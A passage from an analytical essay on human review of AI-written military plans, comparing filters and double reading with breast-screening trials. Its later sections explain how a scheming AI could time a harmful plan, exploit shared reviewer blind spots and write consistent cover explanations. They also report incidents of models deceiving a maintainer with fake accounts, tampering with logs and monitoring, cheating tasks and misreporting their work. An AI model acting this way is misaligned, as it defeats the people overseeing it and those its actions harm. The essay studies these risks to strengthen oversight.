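| Filter, d′ of 1.5 | 509 | 7.9 | 180 |

The last row is there because the sound plans that reach her are the ones the software flagged as odd. If they look odd to her as well, she will find it harder to tell them from bad ones. She will still stop more bad plans than she would without the filter, but she will also reject more of the sound ones.

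With this filter, the reviewer can stop at most 90% of the bad plans, however careful she is. A reviewer who would have caught 95% of them unaided does worse with the filter. One who would have caught half needs to catch at least 56% of the bad plans that still reach her to break even.

### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either that standard or a procedure in which an AI system first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more.

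*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of readings and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which counted interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan.

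| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI. The trial mainly aimed to show that the new procedure would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which rules out a 20% rise but doesn't establish a fall.

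The higher detection rate may overstate the benefit. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been found within two years. Finding them early may have helped the women, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of the most common non-invasive cancer, which suggests that the extra cancers were not mainly of the most harmless kind.

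Sorting the scans made cancer more common in a small group and rarer in the rest. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, analysed data from the first 80,000 women. Radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of the scans that scored 10 and in about one in 1,000 of the others. They found six cancers among the 30,464 scans that scored 7 or less.

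Lång and colleagues intended the radiologists to respond to this difference. They expected radiologists who knew a scan's score to object more readily when cancer was likely and less readily when it was not, as the best cut-off requires. The trial has not yet shown that this happened. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the team was still running the AI on the control group's scans to find out when the final results were published. MASAI also tested sorting together with other changes, so the improvement could have come from the marks on the images.

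The radiologists were told to recall every woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1% unless the AI was obviously wrong. They recalled 39% of these women, so they did not simply obey the score.

### Leaving cases unread

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. A filter that removes cases altogether saves more work but takes a greater risk.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the screening of 461,818 women in Germany. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use an AI system that tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal". Among the women screened with AI support, 59% of scans got this tag. Radiologists still read these scans, but in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for scans the AI had not classified. Of the nearly 155,000 women whose scans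 were tagged "normal", radiologists recalled 1,905 and found 20 cancers.

Detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group than in the control group, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the system, calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower than in the control group. But the 20 cancers are only those that radiologists found, and they may have missed others because the tag led them to expect nothing.

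In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied an AI risk score to 114,229 past scans from an American hospital to assess the downsides of a filter. They knew which women had developed cancer within a year and which of those cancers the radiologists had caught.

| | Filter removes 36% of scans | Filter removes 75% of scans |
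|---|---|---|
| Prevalence before filtering | 0.76% | 0.76% |
| Prevalence among remaining scans | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Cancers removed | 49 | 223 |
| Removed cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Remaining cancers that radiologists had missed | 129 | 66 |

Nobody knows how much radiologists would improve with fewer scans and a higher prevalence of cancer, so Bernstein and colleagues tried several assumptions. With the milder filter, radiologists would catch as many cancers as before if they found 30 of the 129 they had missed. With the stronger filter, they would lose 141 cancers that they used to catch, and would catch fewer overall even if they found all 66 of the previously missed cancers that the filter left in.

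The software and the radiologists tended to have trouble with the same cancers. Radiologists had caught 90% of the cancers that the stronger filter left in, but only 63% of those it removed. A filter's misses therefore add fewer undetected cancers than they would if the two kinds of error were unrelated, but radiologists had still found most of the cancers this one removed.

### Why plans are harder to sort

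A filter needs examples of what it should catch. The AI in MASAI was developed using more than 200,000 examinations, with over 10,000 cancers marked on the basis of biopsies. No armed force is likely to have 10,000 confirmed catastrophic plans. Developers could train a filter on common faults, such as fuel errors, but it might then send reviewers the plans with those faults and withhold from them a plan to strike a hospital.

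Setting the threshold also requires known outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, reports that sorting designs found about as many cancers as standard screening, with 11% fewer recalls. In each study, the threshold was chosen to keep detection at the programme's past level, which partly explains why detection was similar. A military organisation can't set a threshold this way if it doesn't know how many bad plans its reviewers used to stop.

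The filter's misses would also be hard to discover. In the example, 9,491 plans go ahead unread, and one of them is bad. Reviewing a random 500 of them would nearly double the reviewer's work but have only about a 5% chance of including the bad one. A cancer missed in breast screening usually becomes apparent eventually, but a mistaken strike may not.

Sorting cannot catch an error in the data that the filter relies on. If the software reads the same target list as the planning system, and that list labels a school as a base, the software will rate an attack on the school as routine and no person will see the plan. Sorting may also create a new form of automation complacency, in which people treat plans that the filter did not send to a reviewer as though someone had checked them.

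Under MASAI's design, reviewers would still read every plan, but not every organisation would save work. The trial saved time by removing second readings, so an organisation with only one reviewer per plan would instead have to add readings for the riskiest plans.

### When reviewing everything is worse

An organisation may do better by sending its reviewers fewer cases, even if its filter is not very accurate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires as requests from a coding agent accumulate. Software scored each of 125 proposed actions for danger. Those above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

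The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has done a certain number of reviews, C. After that, her chance of catching one is

1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C)

and it never falls below 0.2. If C is 25, she is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until she reaches 20% at 65.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
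|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the organisation sends reviewers too few actions, the software runs some dangerous ones without review, but if it sends too many, harmless actions take up the attention reviewers need for the dangerous ones.

This is a simulation with no real reviewers, and Turan states that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so the simulation also does not represent a search for rare ones.

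We can apply the same fatigue curve to a rare danger. Suppose that one of 200 plans is bad, and C is 25. A reviewer who reads all 200 has about a 38% chance of catching it. If she reads only 25 chosen at random, she makes no mistakes on those, but her chance of catching the bad plan falls to 12.5% because it usually isn't among them. If a filter includes it in her 25 plans 90% of the time, her chance rises to 90%. So reducing her workload helps only if the software selects the bad plan often enough, which in this example means more than 38% of the time.

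Evidence on how quickly people tire is mixed. Anthropic's testers caught much less late in a session, though fatigue may not have been the only cause. Buser's airport screeners viewed more than 200 images in an average session without an overall decline in performance, so Turan's curve would be much too steep for them. An organisation would need to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire before deciding how many plans to withhold.

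Limiting the number of reviews reduces fatigue, but it doesn't make the reviewer less trusting. It makes bad plans less rare among those reviewed only if they are more likely than sound plans to be selected. Because the simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue, the model also leaves out the safer option of spreading the same plans over more people or more days.

### Adding a second reviewer

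If two reviewers each catch 70% of bad plans and their misses are unrelated, the second should catch 70% of the plans the first misses, and together they should catch 91%. Suppose instead that a fifth of bad plans show no sign of trouble in the material both reviewers see, and that each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the others. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only 79%.

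Breast screening looks more like the second case. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In a programme that finds about five per 1,000, doubling the reading therefore increases detection by roughly a tenth. In MASAI's control group, two radiologists read each scan, and 93 of 355 cancers were still found only later. Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies, only about 20–30% of such interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan, and a second radiologist has little chance of finding a cancer that the scan doesn't show.

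People may also work less hard when they know that someone else will check. In the simple payment model from earlier, a reviewer chooses effort e = Rp, where R is her pay for each correct result and p is the AI's error rate. If a second reviewer independently catches a share e₂ of the errors, the first one's effort matters only for the remainder, and she chooses

e = Rp × (1 − e₂)

Suppose that Rp is 0.5 and that both reviewers are on the same terms. Alone, each would catch half of the errors. As a pair, each reduces her effort to one-third, and together they catch 56% of the errors, instead of the 75% they would catch if each worked as hard as she does alone. Adding the second reviewer therefore doubles the organisation's payroll but raises the catch rate by only six percentage points. The organisation could avoid some of this drop in effort by measuring each reviewer separately, for instance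 on planted cases.

Whether the second reviewer can see the first one's decision also matters. In the Swedish region where MASAI took place, the second radiologist can see it, whereas in Germany the two read the scan independently before any discussion. The German arrangement seems better suited to plans, because a second officer who sees that a colleague has approved a plan has one more reason to trust it.

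The organisation then needs a rule for disagreements. If either reviewer can reject a plan, and each wrongly rejects a different 5% of the sound ones, together they will reject nearly 10%. Screening programmes limit such errors by sending disputed scans to a meeting of radiologists, which takes more time.

Software can serve as the second reader. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist and an AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. This saves less labour than it first appears to, because people have to settle more disagreements. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated such a system on 275,900 cases. Human workload fell by 30–45%, but the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

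An AI may be a useful partner because it misses different things than people do. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI missed eight of 95 cancers, and seven of those eight appeared as masses. Fifteen cancers were missed by at least one human first reader, and four of these appeared as asymmetries or patches of increased density, a type the AI never missed. These numbers are small, but they are some reason to choose a second reviewer for different knowledge as well as general ability. For example, a plan might go to one officer who understands air operations and another who knows the civilian surroundings.

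A second reviewer is a good remedy when one person has a lapse or stops looking too early. But she sees the same long run of sound plans, so rarity and trust in a system with a good record affect her too. If both reviewers read the same wrong label, their agreement doesn't correct it. MASAI's results were no worse when most scans had only one human reader, so an organisation with few staff could reserve the second review for suspect plans. In the sorting example, that would mean 509 extra reviews instead of 10,000.

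### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Asking the reviewer to judge first is meant to reduce this influence. MASAI applied the idea in part. Radiologists read each scan before turning on the AI's marks, but they could see its risk score from the start.

The German study used a stricter version for the scans that the AI rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read the scan without knowing the AI's rating. If she called it unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses made up 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

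Scans in this category took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for unclassified ones. If that 69-second difference were typical, the alerts would have added about 43 hours of reading, or 13 minutes for each cancer. Some of that time is probably because the scans were harder to read, and the figure leaves out the later meetings and examinations. No group in the study saw the AI's findings first, so the study measures the benefit of a prompted second look but not how much the order of work contributed.

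Other evidence suggests that withholding the AI's answer may help little. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy let the AI decide the statements on which it was confident and left the rest to people. On the rest, people were about equally accurate whether or not they saw the AI's assessment. Combining people's own judgements with the AI's would have added almost nothing. When people had to decide every case themselves, hiding the AI's assessment made them significantly less accurate. But the experiment counted all errors equally, and automating the confident cases would be dangerous if a single confident error could be catastrophic.

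Plan review has a further difficulty. The plan is itself the AI's answer, so to judge first, a reviewer would have to produce something of her own before opening it. Writing a complete plan would take most of the time the software saved, but she could spend a few minutes listing what any sound plan must include and avoid. In the currency task described earlier, a reviewer who had written down "two transactions" could have compared that note with a plan that contained only one.

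Hiding a single fact takes even less time. Before approving a target, an organisation could show an analyst a recent, unlabelled image of the site and ask what the building is used for. At five minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours. In Minab, an analyst who had never seen the words "IRGC facility" would have had less reason to explain away the new walls and separate entrance. She might still have expected a military building if nearly every site she saw was one, and she could have learned nothing from an image taken before the walls went up.

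## When the bad plan is chosen and not random

An outdated map leads to bad plans regardless of who reviews them or when. A misaligned AI, however, could write sound plans for as long as that served its aims, and submit a harmful one only when a single approval would be enough to achieve them.

### Why a misaligned AI might wait

Training rewards an AI for good behaviour and changes it when it behaves badly. Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that an AI with a different goal, if it understands that it is in training, therefore has a reason to behave well until nobody can change or stop it. He calls such an AI a schemer. His example is a robot whose developers train it to go to point A, although its own goal is to reach point B. The robot goes to A throughout training, so its developers see no need to change it, and it heads for B once they no longer can.

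Carlsmith mainly worries that this strategy would suit a very wide range of goals. Few goals match what the developers intended, but many are easier to achieve with more power, so training might well give an AI one of those. In 2023 he estimated a chance of about 25% that an AI would use this strategy if it was somewhat more capable than people, pursued its goals coherently and had been trained in the usual ways.

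He expects a schemer to do good work most of the time and bad work only at opportune moments. He contrasts software that a programmer polished to impress a non-technical boss with software written to embezzle money without the boss noticing. The boss may miss the faults in both, but only the embezzler designed the faults to escape the boss's notice.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a sudden failure of many AI systems at once. In his account, AI systems that seek influence first gain it by being useful and looking harmless. People correct small failures as they appear, and may do it so well that no medium-sized failure serves as a warning. Eventually society depends on these systems so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together, and from then on they have less to gain by behaving well. Christiano thought the failure would probably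 come in a period of vulnerability, such as a conflict between states. During such a conflict, armed forces would have the most plans to approve and the least time to review each one.

### How a chosen plan differs from an accident

Random faults usually come in mild and severe forms. Software that confuses two map references will probably send supply trucks to the wrong depot several times before it sends a missile to the wrong building, and reviewers can learn from the earlier errors. An AI that is waiting to submit a catastrophic plan has no reason to make mild errors first, so reviewers may have no earlier bad plan to use for training a filter or writing a planted case.

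A reviewer's average hit rate is also a poor guide to how well she would do against a deliberately chosen bad plan. If four kinds of bad plan are equally common, and she catches 90% of each of the first three kinds but only 10% of the fourth, her average hit rate is 70%. When faults arise at random, 30% of the bad plans get past her, but an AI that always chose the fourth kind would get past her 90% of the time. Real reviewers can be almost this uneven, like the programmers who mostly fixed one hidden defect but almost always missed another.

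Timing matters in the same way. Anthropic's testers stopped far fewer of the dangerous commands that came late in a session, so an AI that could choose when to propose a bad plan would wait until then. A record of which plans people had approved and when would be enough for it to learn this. Planted cases, which already leave out the dangers nobody foresaw, would therefore tend to overstate how well reviewers do against such an AI.

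The AI also writes the explanation that comes with the plan. If the AI makes an accidental error, the fuel table may contradict the route and reveal the error. An AI that intended the harm could make the table and the route consistent, so the reviewer would have to check the plan against information from another source.

### What a run of sound plans proves

If each plan has the same small chance p of being catastrophic, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n plans is (1 − p)ⁿ. As with the earlier run of 300 sound plans, an organisation that has run 10,000 plans without a catastrophe can be 95% confident that p is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would still produce about three catastrophes, on average, in the next 10,000 plans.

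The calculation assumes that future plans resemble past ones. That is reasonable if bad plans come from a software fault and the work stays the same. The assumption fails if the AI is waiting for the right occasion to submit a bad plan, because none of the earlier plans came on such an occasion.

The next table shows how much a clean record should change someone's mind. The starting beliefs are invented.

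| | Belief before | Chance of 10,000 plans without a catastrophe | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI never writes a catastrophic plan | 90% | 100% | 98.9% |
| A random fault makes one plan in 1,000 catastrophic | 9% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| The AI is waiting for a decisive occasion | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

The clean record almost rules out a random fault. But a safe AI and one that is waiting would both certainly have produced that record, so the odds between them stay at 90 to 1. The chance that the AI is waiting rises slightly because a random fault is now less likely.

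To learn anything about an AI that is waiting for a chance to betray it, the organisation would have to count the AI's opportunities instead of its plans. Suppose that only five of the 10,000 plans gave the AI an opportunity it considered worth taking. If none of the five led to harm, the organisation could be 95% confident only that the chance of betrayal per opportunity is below about 45%. If there were no such opportunities, the record gives no evidence of what the AI would do with one. The organisation can't easily tell these cases apart, since it doesn't know which opportunities the AI would regard as decisive.

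### One decisive plan and several reviewers

If there is only one bad plan and it is decisive, a reviewer who catches 70% of bad plans has a 30% chance of passing it, and no later success makes up for that. Two such reviewers whose misses are unrelated would both pass it 9% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, the chance stays at 30%, even with ten reviewers. Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI safety methods in general, that layers of protection help only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated.

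Weaknesses that reviewers share do more harm when the bad plan is chosen rather than random. The table pairs the earlier reviewer, who catches 90% of three kinds of bad plan and 10% of the fourth, with a second reviewer who is weak on either the same kind or a different one, assuming that their misses within each kind are unrelated.

| | Random bad plan gets through | Best-chosen bad plan gets through |
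|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 90% |
| Two reviewers with the same weakness | 21% | 81% |
| Two reviewers with different weaknesses | 5% | 9% |

A colleague with the same weakness as the first reviewer helps a little against random faults, but adds almost nothing against an AI that knows the weakness. In that case, a colleague with a different weakness cuts the risk from 90% to 9%. Two officers who took the same course and read the same screen are closer to the shared-weakness case (the middle row) than you would expect from their separate signatures.

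If a reviewer mistakes a deliberately harmful plan for an ordinary error and asks for another, the AI can try again. Even if the reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each harmful plan, at least one gets through in 51% of cases after two attempts and 83% after five. Quick replacements make it easier for an officer to object, but when the rejected plan would have been catastrophic, someone should find out why the AI wrote it before it writes any more.

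The AI can choose the plan, but it has to choose one that could do decisive harm, which gives the reviewer an advantage. Suppose only 50 of 10,000 plans could do irreversible damage, and a misaligned AI would use one of them. The prevalence that matters is then one in 50 rather than one in 10,000, so the best cut-off for flagging any of those 50 is far less strict. Sorting plans by the damage they could do also avoids guessing which ones look suspicious. This would help less in a bombing campaign, where almost every plan could kill people.

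### Test awareness in current models

Developers can't wait for a decisive occasion to find out how an AI behaves, so they stage such occasions in tests. Carlsmith distinguishes traps, which mislead the AI about its chances of getting away with misbehavior, from honest tests, which make it in the AI's best interest to reveal its aims. A trap is useful only if the AI believes it is real. An honest test is hard to design for a scheming AI because nobody knows what the AI wants, and it may prefer to hold out for more than the test offers.

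Current models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in 96% of runs considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

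The 96% resembles a hit rate, but the news report gives no false-alarm rate, which would be how often the model considered the possibility of a test during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, the model's d′ for telling tests from ordinary work would be zero. At 10%, it would be about 3, better than most of the human reviewers in the experiments above. Considering the possibility of a test is also different from believing in it, and neither shows that the model behaved differently as a result.

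One experiment suggests that an AI may behave better in an announced exercise than in operations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a programming task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and the author calls it very tentative.

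The same post reports that automatic graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The author skimmed the solutions and at first thought the graders were wrong, because the model's account of its work was so convincing. On a closer look, the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, but by enough to matter. A plan reviewer who reads the summary and skims the annexes could make the same mistake.

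Anthropic has looked for test awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that the company's reviewers linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way the choices changed, or by how much. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test makes the results look too good, but one that decides nothing is real may become more reckless.

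XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in their tests. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

### What the published incidents show

The closest published case to an AI deceiving the person who must approve its work happened in July 2026, when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. It was the most serious case, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports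 unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

AISI then repeated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies. Someone reading the model's reasons could therefore have misunderstood why it attacked.

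The incident shows that a current model will deceive an approver when that helps with its task. But the model was trying to finish the exercise at hand, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it had behaved well beforehand to earn the maintainer's trust.

Anthropic disclosed four more incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) blames its own operational security and two faults in the models. Those faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, don't require a long-term plan.

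These incidents also show that a record can look clean because nobody has looked in the right place. One happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set containing it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

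A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years, so Anthropic practically had to use software. But a Claude model that reviews other Claude models may share their blind spots. Another limitation is that Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, which a harmful plan on an ordinary planning system would not leave.

OpenAI's agents have come closer to concealment. 凤凰网 reports that they tried to alter records of their activity and weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work. Their written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR, an outside evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. An agent that writes down its intention to change the logs is not yet good at deception, but reviewers can't count on agents always writing this down. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning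 when they knew they were being monitored. 凤凰网 also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models.

### Why a chosen plan might still fail

A catastrophic plan may be easy to notice. An unprovoked attack on a capital city would need approval from many people, including lawyers, aircrews and commanders who had never seen the original recommendation. If five people must each approve part of the plan, and each independently has a 30% chance of missing the danger, the chance that all five miss it is 0.24%.

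This argument is strong for plans that look monstrous as a whole, but weaker when the harm depends on one false detail that everyone receives from the same source. Five reviewers who rely on the same database entry may be little more likely to catch an error in it than one reviewer would be. The wrong label on the school in Minab passed every stage of approval, even though no one had designed it to.

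A schemer might also be too cautious to try. Carlsmith points out that people who caught one would gain a real example to study and to show to others, so a schemer might hold back until it was extremely confident of success. Such confidence would be hard to reach while people were setting traps for it. We can put this as a simple bet. Let q be the chance that someone stops the plan, G what the AI gains if the plan succeeds, and L what it loses if it is caught. It should act only if

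(1 − q) × G > q × L

With a single reviewer who stops 70% of such plans, G must be more than 2.3 times L. If a second safeguard stops half of the plans she misses, q rises to 85% and G must be more than 5.7 times L. Imperfect review can therefore deter some attempts that it would not have caught.

Deterrence depends on what the AI believes and what it has to lose. If its developers are about to replace it anyway, L may be close to zero, so even a small chance of success is worth taking. A deterred AI also produces the same clean record as a safe one. Deterrence lasts only as long as the checks do, and an armed force that shortens its reviews when war breaks out lowers q just when G is likely to be highest.

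The best evidence on the other side is that most misbehaviour observed so far has been impulsive and often clumsy. In one AISI evaluation, which had accidentally been misconfigured so that it was impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's December 2025 report by the law firm CMS, reports that models could underperform strategically when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they had tried to do so spontaneously. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in its newest model remained low.

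One reply is that patient deception is the kind least likely to appear in a list of incidents. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some. In simulated tests that told models to break out of a restricted environment, recent models also escaped notice more often than earlier ones, so future attempts may be less clumsy.

But this reply can't explain away every absence of evidence, or nothing could count against the theory. Moderately capable schemers should sometimes make mistakes that people can detect. In a reply to a comment on his post, Christiano expected that most plausible attempts by AI systems to corrupt the sensors people rely on would go through stages with detectable hints. He thought this protection would fail only quite late. So the lack of clear cases so far is some evidence that scheming is uncommon in the models people have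 studied closely. It is weaker evidence about more capable models, which would leave fewer hints.

According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. An elaborate plan to start a war by deception would probably meet both conditions, but a false coordinate in a list of 1,000 targets might be easy to hide and take little reasoning.
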